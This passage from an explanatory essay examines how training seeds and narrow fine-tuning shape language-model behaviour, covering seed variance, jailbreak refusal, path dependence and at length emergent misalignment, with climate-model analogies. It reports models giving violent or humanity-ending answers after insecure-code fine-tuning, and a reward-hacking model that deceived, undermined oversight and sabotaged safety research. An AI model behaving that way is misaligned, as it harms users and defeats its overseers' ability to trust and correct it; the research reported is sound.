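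Collecting 1,000 answers from each run would cut the sampling noise to 1.4 points, but no number of answers from a single run can show how much another run would differ. Three runs give only a rough estimate. Even if the true rates follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation stretches from about half the measured value to six times that value.

Researchers can also remove the randomness in word choice by making the model always pick the most probable next word. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a test that did this and changed only the fine-tuning seed, so all the variation in scores came from training. This variation was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

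Findings about a model's internals can also vary with the seed. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a study of how training changes a model's internal features. In that study, 146 features passed a strict test of statistical significance, but the feature with the largest effect ranked first in only one of five runs with different seeds.

### Scattered and clustered outcomes

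*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of seeds in pre-training. It compares ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where the loss had jumped during training.

The individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. On two science tests, kappa was about 0.5. If a question has four options and each model chooses them equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two models pick the same answer about five times in eight.

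Two sets of runs can have the same average and standard deviation but different patterns of outcomes. If half of the runs score 40% and the other half 60%, the average is 50% and the standard deviation is 10 points. Both figures are the same if the scores are spread evenly between about 33% and 67%. The two clusters in the first case suggest that training settles into one of two distinct ways of behaving, and only clusters would count as organised in the way that Lorenz's tornado is.

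Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found clusters of this kind. In one experiment, they trained small language models to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, based on grammatical structure, and a cruder one based on word order. In "the dog that has barked is asleep", a word-order rule might move "has" to the front when English requires "is". They then tested models trained with 80 different seeds on sentences for which the two rules give different results. Most of the six-layer models scored 100% because they consistently applied the grammatical rule, and some scored 0% because they consistently applied the word-order rule.

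In their second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5, a family of pre-trained language models. They replaced part of the final layers with random values 80 times and trained each version further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter versions split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its models never learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing.

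Clusters can be an artifact of a test that counts only fully correct answers, since a small difference in skill may turn a fail into a pass. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis using the loss on the correct answers, which changes smoothly. Both experiments still showed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak. The distribution of ordinary training loss across runs had only one peak, so someone monitoring that loss alone would not have noticed the split.

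Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the reason in ten seeds at each of the five model sizes in PolyPythias, using tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The skill appeared abruptly, at a different time in each run, and coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a language model uses. They then copied the new attention patterns into a version of the model saved just before the skill appeared. This gave that version most of the ability, so a run seems to lack the skill because it hasn't yet found the right patterns.

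Larger models do not always behave more uniformly across seeds. All the 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 relearned the multiple-choice format, as Baherwani and colleagues saw in their larger models. But in the question-forming experiment, the three-layer models formed a single group at around 70%, and the clusters appeared only with six layers. The extra layers made each model more consistent, but the seed still affected which rule it followed.

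These clusters are organised outcomes, but they are not examples of the second butterfly effect. A new seed at the start of training is a large change, and it has no narrow topic from which an effect could spread.

### Refusal and other dispositions

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested refusal in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with billion-parameter models pre-trained on 25 different data collections, with three seeds for each collection. Each model then went through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each model to each of about 3,200 harmful requests worded to get around safety training, and corrected for sampling noise when comparing the models' responses.

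Pre-training data and chance contributed about equally to differences in how often models refused. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the particular pre-training run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the data's share could be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

The pre-training run mostly determined which requests a model refused. Chang and colleagues correlated the refusal rates of pairs of models, request by request. The correlation was 0.98 for models that shared a pre-training run, 0.81 for models that shared only the data, and just slightly lower, at 0.78, for models trained on different data. Two runs on the same data can therefore produce models that refuse about equally often but refuse noticeably different requests.

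Chang and colleagues also repeated one pre-training run twice with the same seed, and so with the same starting weights and data order. Both repeats used the same type of hardware, so they differed only in the tiny numerical discrepancies that arise when graphics processors vary the order of operations. The models built on them had a correlation of 0.85, which is much closer to the figure for different seeds than to the figure for a shared run.

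This experiment is better evidence of sensitive dependence than any comparison of seeds, because its runs began in exactly the same state. It extends the finding about small image networks to language models with a billion parameters, and to their behavior as well as their weights. But the discrepancies recur throughout training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a single small change. It also covers only one seed.

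Changing the seed in fine-tuning can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that further training made models more harmful in every case, but one small Llama model's harmfulness score afterward was either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. That was the largest gap between seeds, and it includes some noise from the random choice of words.

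Evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, is mixed. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports three runs that trained a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning tasks. When the model was rewarded only for the final outcome, its success rates were 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8%. Results from a second training method also closely matched each other and were about 20 points higher, so the seed hardly mattered for comparing the two methods.

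In *Why2Speak* (2026), the seed mattered more than the reward. The experiment compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, and measured how strongly a model's behaviour depended on its written reasoning. The three runs with the accuracy reward gave values of 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so even the direction of the effect changed with the seed. The three runs with the faithfulness reward gave 0.063, 0.080 and 0.110. The averages for the two rewards differ by less than 0.06, while the runs with the accuracy reward span 0.18. With only one run per reward, either reward could have scored higher, depending on the seed.

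Three runs are too few to show whether outcomes form clusters. Larger collections of training records are beginning to appear. *SimHack* (2026) describes one with ten seeds per model for one kind of reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the task). Records like these could show whether reward hacking develops at about the same rate in every run or develops in only some of them.

### The debate on path dependence

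Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, discuss these questions as path dependence. Training is highly path-dependent if the order of training and chance events along the way determine what kind of model results. If path dependence is low, runs with the same data and method produce similar models despite such differences.

Under high path dependence, two models might pass the same safety tests for different reasons, one because it has the intended goals and the other because it has learned what testers reward. The developer would have to test every run and correct problems early, but could discard a bad model and try another seed. Under low path dependence, findings about one run would apply to the next, but trying another seed wouldn't fix a bad result. The developer would have to change the data or the method.

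Those who expect high path dependence can point to the BERT copies. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the 100 copies fall into two groups in separate basins. One group had learned something about syntax, and the other treated a sentence more like a bag of words. Accidents may also matter in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training material. If its first few successful answers happen to share an irrelevant habit, training may reward the habit along with the success, and the habit will then appear in more later answers.

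The opposing view is that the seed matters little when a model trains on a large and varied body of text. In PolyPythias, the models mostly went through the same phases of learning at similar times, whatever the seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of a small language model and reports "an astonishing degree of universality" in its large-scale internal structure. On this view, the BERT result arose because the fine-tuning task was narrow and allowed an obvious shortcut, which broader data would rule out.

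Neither position fits all the evidence. Low path dependence describes average scores and the broad course of pre-training well, but it doesn't fit refusal, where much of the pattern depends on the individual run rather than the data, even after identical safety training. The question remains open for reinforcement learning, because the argument about self-reinforcing habits is plausible but the runs in *MLToolBench* stayed close together.

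A developer who compares two data collections by training one model on each can easily rank them in the wrong order. Chang and colleagues found that this happened 23.4% of the time, taking the order given by the average of six models per collection as correct. A single model typically missed the average response rate for its data by 3.4 percentage points, and using three pre-training runs reduced the error to 2.0 points.

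## How narrow training data can change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it give harmful answers on subjects the examples never mention. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is the closest thing in AI training to Lorenz's second butterfly effect, in which a small local disturbance causes a large, organised event far away. Control experiments show that the content of the examples usually matters, but researchers still disagree about why the change spreads.

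### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that had a security hole. The fine-tuned model also gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for wiping out humanity.

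The model did this only some of the time. The original study's 20% misalignment rate comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The 6% rate is the better guide to how far the behaviour had spread, because nobody chose those questions for their results.

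Betley and colleagues also ran the neutral control that the second sense requires. When they fine-tuned the model on secure code, the broad misalignment did not appear. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that models trained on the insecure code also do not become broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for it. The broad misalignment therefore comes from examples in which the assistant slips a security hole into the work of a user who did not ask for one.

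Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and, less consistently, in other models. In one of their tests, a model has to finish a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. When fine-tuned on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but when fine-tuned on insecure code, it described hunting the person down with a gun.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training on wrong answers in each field produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting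 a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Controls give less clear results when humans wrote the training answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Fine-tuning can evidently weaken a model's good behaviour somewhat whatever the examples contain. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore count only the difference between a model trained on insecure code and one trained on secure code.

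### What "far" and "organised" mean here

Domingues and colleagues count a harmful answer as a sign of broad change only if both the question and the harmful content of the answer fall outside the subject of the training data. If a model fine-tuned on insecure code writes malware on request, for example, that does not count. They sorted 3,202 test items into 15 subjects and, for each fine-tuned model, discarded the items on its own training subject.

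They then measured eight behaviours separately: abusive language, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, making up facts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some of these were common even before fine-tuning, so Domingues and colleagues expressed each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

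shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the behaviour now appears in every answer. A behaviour that rises from 10% to 55% of answers has a shift of 0.5, and so does one that rises from 50% to 75%.

Across eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, the average shift ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. In the most affected model, Ministral-3-14B, all eight behaviours got worse, by amounts ranging from 0.18 for weapons to 0.73 for making up facts. That model also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its false statements may reflect lost knowledge. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same questions but good answers, and the controls produced almost no shift.

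The behaviours tend to change together, but only loosely. Domingues and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model the eight questions from the original experiment and calculated a single misalignment rate. That rate accounts for about 60% of the variation in the eight-behaviour profiles. It predicts hostility to humans well (79% of the variation) and deception poorly (28%). Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Fine-tuning on the insecure-code dataset produced an average misalignment rate of zero across the eight models, yet discrimination rose by 0.18.

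So the effect is organised roughly like a change of personality. Much of it follows one underlying shift, and the rest depends on the data. Wang and colleagues also found differences between datasets. Their models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations. Because the behaviour varies in this way, a single misalignment rate is a poor description of what the fine-tuning did.

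### Old bird names and rewards for bad answers

Narrow training can also change unrelated behaviour in ways that aren't harmful. In a second experiment from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then behaved in other ways as if it were in the 19th century. For example, it stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Marks and colleagues connect the two by pointing out that a person who uses those bird names is more likely to say there are 38 states.

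The result is useful because it shows that narrow training can change behaviour broadly even when the training data is harmless. Insecure code might cause trouble simply by weakening a model's safety training, which could let all sorts of bad behaviour return. Old bird names contain nothing that would weaken safety training, and if the model gives a number of US states that is wrong today but was right in a particular period, that is hard to explain as general damage.

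Emergent misalignment also appears in reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of example answers. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on questions about code, health, law and car maintenance. An automatic grader rewarded inaccurate answers in one set of runs and accurate answers in the other. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned on unrelated questions as training went on. The original model's reasoning often included reminders that it was ChatGPT. After training, the models rewarded for inaccurate answers sometimes adopted another identity, such as a "bad boy persona".

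This result answers an objection to the earlier experiments. Another model, instructed to give wrong answers, had written most of the bad answers used for fine-tuning. Thousands of such answers might carry traces of a bad character in their tone or choice of words, and the fine-tuned model might have copied that character. A reward is a number, with no tone or wording to copy, so the broad character must have come mostly from the model itself.

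MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied a case closer to real development. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and the cheating led to broader misalignment. Owain Evans, a co-author of the insecure-code paper, describes a later test of the model in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The researchers ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help with safety research in a real codebase, and it tried to sabotage the work.

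Training a model to cheat does not always change its behaviour so broadly. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored zero for misalignment on their main test. It did become more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but these behaviours are much closer to cheating than robbing a bank is.

### Why a narrow lesson might spread

The leading explanation starts with pre-training, when a model has to learn how different sorts of people write and behave in order to predict the next words of novels, forum arguments and interviews. Marks and colleagues call these characters personas. In their account, later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each new training example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is, because some characters are more likely than others to give the answer it contains.

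Some invented numbers show how strong this can be. Suppose a model initially gives a weight of 1% to a malicious programmer and 99% to an honest one. The malicious programmer slips in an unrequested security hole half of the time, and the honest one does so once in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, one insecure example raises the weight on the malicious programmer from 1% to

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

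If the user asked for the security hole and both programmers would have complied, the weight stays at 1%. This matches the control in which the user requests insecure code. Real training is far more gradual than a single application of Bayes' rule, but it also strengthens whatever makes the training answers more probable.

Researchers can then look for such characters inside the network. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern of change in those numbers. In a method called steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model is running and see how its answers change.

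Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke the model's activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They compared each feature's average activity on a set of test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features with the most relevant increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these to see which would make it misaligned. Ten features stood out, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced their misalignment.

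The most powerful was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Several others concerned sarcasm. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to their likely sources among a million web documents. These sources included recurring stories about villains and domination.

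Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets share much the same direction. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Most of the similarities were above 0.8, according to Li, Dai and colleagues' summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

That does not explain why training uses a general direction when the examples would also fit a narrow rule, such as "write insecure code, and otherwise behave normally". In a second paper (2026), Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions and found that the general one was much easier to reach, by their measures of efficiency and stability.

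A simplified calculation shows why an efficient direction wins. Suppose fine-tuning can raise the log-odds of a bad answer in two ways. Each unit of movement g along a general direction raises them by a on every subject. Each unit of movement n along a narrow direction raises them by b, but only for code. On coding questions the total rise is

ag + bn.

Gradient descent moves along each direction in proportion to its effect, so g and n grow in the ratio a to b. The general direction therefore contributes a²/(a² + b²) of the total effect, which is 90% if a is three times b. The coding examples don't penalise the resulting change in behaviour on other subjects, so that change remains.

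Now suppose the total rise in log-odds is 5, and bad answers start at log-odds of −2 for code and −7 for everything else. The share of bad answers rises from 12% to 95% on coding questions. On other questions, the log-odds rise by 4.5, and the share of bad answers rises from about 0.1% to 8%. A model can therefore learn its narrow task almost completely and misbehave only occasionally on other subjects.

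Schreiber and Goldstein saved several models at intervals during fine-tuning and found that broad misalignment appeared late. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became detectable. This is surprising if the general direction is the easy way to learn the task, because misalignment should then develop alongside it. The calculation above offers a possible explanation. When bad answers on coding questions have reached 62%, they are still below 1% on other subjects. The general direction affects both from the start, but harmful answers on other subjects are initially much rarer, so they take longer to become noticeable. Whether real models follow this pattern is unknown, and tracking the direction and the answers together during training would help to find out.

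Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules, looking for a narrow solution. No run produced a model that learned the task equally well and behaved noticeably better on other questions. This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to find, although changing the learning rate is a fairly weak way to search for a narrow one.

The main rival explanation is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, which gives this explanation some support. But Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so loss of safety training cannot fully explain the effect.

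### How far the effect reaches

Li and colleagues accept that the effects of narrow training spread, but argue that they do so in an ordinary and predictable way. On their account, a question that people see as unrelated to the training data may be quite close to it in the model's representations.

To test this, researchers took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They ran each prompt through the model before fine-tuning, recorded its activations, and measured their distance from the average activations for the training data. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the higher its answers tended to score. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07, so the pattern is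 not simply due to some prompts inviting bad answers.

The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that gave the best result. For three of the four datasets, which consist of bad advice, the correlation may also reflect how open-ended the prompts were, since open-ended prompts lay closer to these datasets and leave more room for an evil answer. Openness did not explain the pattern for insecure code.

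Changing the format of the data had a surprisingly large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, so that a question about blood donation became a request to write a function that gives the same wrong answer. They did the same with a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and turned insecure code into advice. On average, the code versions were 52.5% less effective at producing misalignment. If a model were only inferring a bad character from bad content, the format should matter much less. A defender of the persona explanation could reply that people reveal more about themselves when they give advice than when they fill in code templates, but this would need to be tested separately.

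*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similar sensitivity to superficial features. In its first experiments, a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. Much of this apparent ease depended on differences in the length of the answers, though the models could still be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour once length was evened out.

Li and colleagues also found that different narrow datasets do not always produce the same direction. In one model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, much as Soligo and colleagues had found. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from the model trained on bad medical advice cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised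 it to 15.3%.

This is strong evidence against a single "evil" direction that all bad data activates, but weaker evidence against personas in general. Wang and colleagues had already found ten relevant features, and different datasets activated different combinations of them. The persona account also allows different harmful personas, such as a careless doctor and a treacherous programmer, to have different directions.

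Li and colleagues' other argument against personas compares fine-tuned models with models that were only told to be evil. With the evil instruction, the average correlation between distance and evilness was close to zero, so the instruction seems to affect near and distant prompts alike. But the four models differed widely. The correlation was −0.66 in one, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in another. The instruction clearly works differently from fine-tuning in some models, but I would not say, as Li and colleagues do, that its effect shows no trend with distance at all.

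Distance doesn't explain everything either. When Li and colleagues added a random word fragment to the end of a question, the evilness of the answers often changed a great deal, and distance did not predict how it would change.

The two accounts can be combined. Pre-training supplies the characters, and the position and form of the training data influence which prompts bring them out. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which this depended almost entirely on how close a prompt was to the training data. They fine-tuned models on acceptable answers, such as advice to select farm animals by sex, and then asked about fairness between men and women, a subject the models represent in a similar way. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%, depending on the model. On the original emergent-misalignment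 questions, which are less closely related to the training data, the rate stayed at 2% or below.

### When good training stays narrow

Good examples often fail to change a model's whole character, even though a few thousand bad examples can. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character frequently changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

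Bakman and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to prevent the harm in their privacy task by mixing general safety examples into the fine-tuning data. These examples did not reliably help, even when they outnumbered the task examples four to one, but examples of good answers about privacy did.

The example of the invented programmers illustrates one possible reason for the asymmetry. One insecure example raised the weight on the malicious programmer from 1% to 83%, but one secure example would lower it only from 1% to 0.5%, because malicious programmers also write plenty of secure code. Good behaviour in a familiar situation is weak evidence of good character, since many different characters would behave well there.

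Some alignment training does improve behaviour in situations unlike the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though in the test the model faced the dilemmas itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

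This pattern fits the persona account fairly well. Advice and stories give reasons for acting well that apply in many situations, whereas practice on test-like cases can teach a model little more than how to handle those cases. However, the experiments compare training methods and do not show which internal change made the successful ones work.

### The persona and the tornado

If a butterfly ever started a tornado, almost all of the tornado's energy would still come from the surrounding storm. Similarly, in emergent misalignment, the insecure code used for fine-tuning contains no plans to wipe out humanity, and a reward for bad car advice doesn't describe a villain. The model had already learned about villains in pre-training, and a comparatively small amount of fine-tuning led it to act like one.

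Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code moves the parameters in a similar direction again and again, whereas a butterfly's flap disturbs the air only once.

The direction of the effect is also far easier to predict than that of a butterfly's flap. When training on insecure code has a broad effect, it makes models behave more harmfully, and training on good examples can undo this. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, and its misalignment fell to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered it to 0.5%.

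A language model uses the same parameters to answer questions on every subject, so an update made on a coding example can change the answer to a question about money in the same step. The influence does not have to travel, as that of a butterfly's flap would to reach Texas. It also does not require the instability that makes weather hard to forecast. In the calculation with general and narrow directions, the log-odds of a harmful answer on distant subjects rise in fixed proportion to those on code, and no small difference has to grow exponentially.

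## Changing which outcome occurs or how often it occurs

A small change in training can alter which of several possible models a run produces, or how often each kind of model appears. Lorenz thought a butterfly could change which outcome occurs but not how often each kind occurs. Training on insecure code changes these frequencies in at least a few large models, so by Lorenz's standard it is not a butterfly effect in those models. Most of the smaller models had only two runs each, which is too few to tell whether the frequencies changed.

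### Lorenz's two propositions

Lorenz opened his 1972 talk with two propositions, so that his question about butterflies and tornadoes would not seem frivolous. The first was that if one flap can help generate a tornado, so can every earlier and later flap by the same butterfly, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of countless creatures more powerful than butterflies, including people. The second was that a flap that can help generate a tornado can just as well help prevent one.

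Lorenz proposed that, over the years, minuscule disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur. At most they change the order of weather events. If a region has about ten tornadoes a year, an extra flap of a butterfly's wings might move one to a different week or town, but the region would still have about ten a year.

Besides the two propositions, Lorenz's conclusion requires that the disturbance favour neither causing nor preventing tornadoes in the long run. A disturbance that can do both could still cause them more often than it prevents them. The assumption is plausible for a butterfly, but it has to be checked for a change in training data.

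Lorenz also pointed out that nobody can check this on the real atmosphere, because once we disturb it, we can never know what it would have done otherwise. Meteorologists have to compare simulations instead, but researchers who train neural networks can run the training again.

### Forced change and internal variability

Climate scientists draw a related distinction between internal and forced variability. The glossary of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, defines internal variability as the fluctuations of the climate when outside influences are constant or repeat, as the seasons do. Forced variability comes from changes in those influences, such as a rise in greenhouse gases. According to the same glossary, chaos limits how well anyone can predict the state of a system at a particular time, but changes in its statistics may still be predictable.

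Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, ran one climate model 30 times for the years 1920 to 2100, with the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences each time. Nearly all the runs started with air temperatures that differed by only about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees, and within weeks the atmosphere showed no trace of its starting state. Yet every run warmed by about 5 degrees, with a variation of only 0.4 degrees between runs. The tiny differences changed the weather in each run, while the greenhouse gases warmed all of them.

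Over short periods the two are easy to confuse. In a separate simulation with conditions fixed at those of 1850, some 20-year stretches warmed or cooled by as much as 0.2 degrees per decade without any external cause, and the largest ten-year trends were about twice as large. In the simulated years 1990 to 2009, every run had a warming trend over the full 20 years, but some ten-year trends were not upward, so someone looking at only one decade of one run could have missed the warming.

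### The same distinction in training

In training, the data and settings correspond to the greenhouse gases, and the seed corresponds to the tiny differences in starting temperature. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, where the dataset determines the distribution and the seed determines which model is drawn. To measure the effect of a change in the data, researchers should therefore compare the distributions before and after the change, not just one model from each.

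Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a developer trains ten models with ten seeds, measures how often each gives misaligned answers, then changes the data slightly and trains again with the same ten seeds. For each seed i, let bᵢ be the rate before the change and aᵢ the rate after it. Two natural summaries are

mean shift = average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)

mean absolute change = average of |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

In case A, all ten seeds go from 2% to 20%, so the mean shift and the mean absolute change are both 18 percentage points. In case B, five seeds start at 20% and five at 0%, and the two groups swap places. Every model changes by 20 points, so the mean absolute change is 20 points, but the mean shift is zero. A developer who tried only one seed in case B would wrongly conclude either that the new data made the model much worse or that it fixed the problem.

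Case B is the butterfly effect as Lorenz described it. The change in data determines which runs go wrong but not how many. In case A, the change makes every run worse, just as greenhouse gases warm every simulated climate.

The mean shift can also be zero even though the distribution has changed. In a third invented case, C, all ten models start at 10%, and after the change five are at 0% and five at 20%. The average is still 10%, but half of the runs now produce a model twice as bad as any before. To detect this, one can sort the ten rates from lowest to highest before and after the change, ignoring which seed produced which, and average the absolute differences between the two lists.

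| Invented case | Before | After | Mean shift | Mean absolute change | Average gap after sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All ten at 2% | All ten at 20% | 18 points | 18 points | 18 points |
| B | Five at 20%, five at 0% | The same, with the seeds swapped | 0 | 20 points | 0 |
| C | All ten at 10% | Five at 0%, five at 20% | 0 | 10 points | 10 points |

Changes like case C do occur. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small networks to fit a curve through points, and found one point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, they found training examples whose removal made the runs more alike without changing the average much.

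When Zhao and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5, both the data and the seed affected the outcome. The smaller models split into two groups when multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the training mixture. With 5%, most of them failed to relearn the answer format, and with more than 20%, all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or better. Adding questions raised the proportion of runs that succeeded, but at 10% nobody could have predicted which ones would. A researcher with one run per mixture would have seen a sudden jump in ability, at a point that depended partly on the seed.

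The analogy with weather is imperfect in one respect. Lorenz's frequencies are counts over many years of a single atmosphere, so a tornado that comes early in one history may come late in another, and the totals end up about the same. A training run produces only one model. If a developer releases that model, its users are affected by its flaws even if a different seed would have produced a better one. A change like case B may therefore matter a great deal in practice, even though it is not evidence of whether the new data is harmful.

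### Why a neutral control is necessary

In a sensitive system, any edit changes the result, even one that should be irrelevant. Suppose the runs in case B are so sensitive that a harmless edit, such as correcting a spelling mistake, redraws each outcome at random, with an even chance of 20% or 0%. About half of the ten models will then change, and the mean absolute change will be about 10 points. A developer who saw these changes after adding a suspicious example might blame the example, although the spelling correction would have had the same effect.

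Weather researchers have run into this problem because they often change one thing in a simulation, such as the soil moisture in an irrigated area, to see how it affects the weather elsewhere. In *Seeding Chaos* (2018), Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues found that any difference between two runs of a widely used weather model sent tiny numerical errors across the whole map, many times faster than sound. The errors began at around a millionth of a degree, but where there were clouds and rain, they could grow within a day into differences as large as a region of heavy rainfall or a rotating thunderstorm. A researcher could easily mistake such a storm for an effect of the irrigation. In a related talk, *The Issue of Chaos Seeding within Experiments* (2018), the same team presented two statistical methods for separating this noise from the real effect.

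Climate modellers test whether a software change matters by comparing its effect with the effects of many harmless changes. When they move their software to a new computer, rounding differences alter every simulation, so they can't check that the output is identical. They used to simulate several hundred years and ask a senior scientist to approve the results. *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model* (Baker, Hammerling and colleagues, 2015) replaced this with 151 one-year runs that differ only by about 10⁻¹⁴ degrees at the start. The runs soon diverge in detail, but their overall statistics should be the same. A new version of the software passes if its output fits within the spread of these runs.

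A neutral control in fine-tuning has to show how much the model changes after any fine-tuning of the same form, and how much it varies between runs when nothing important is different. Training one copy on secure code is enough to measure the first, but measuring the second requires several runs.

Domingues and colleagues gave each harmful dataset and its control the same seed and settings, and concluded that randomness in training could not explain a difference between the two. That conclusion is too strong, because the two runs make the same random choices but train on different answers, so their parameters separate from the first update. In a sensitive system, that separation could produce different models even if neither set of answers were harmful. Their results are still hard to attribute to chance, because the controls hardly shifted on average. If harmless fine-tuning could easily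 make a model misaligned, more of the controls should have shifted.

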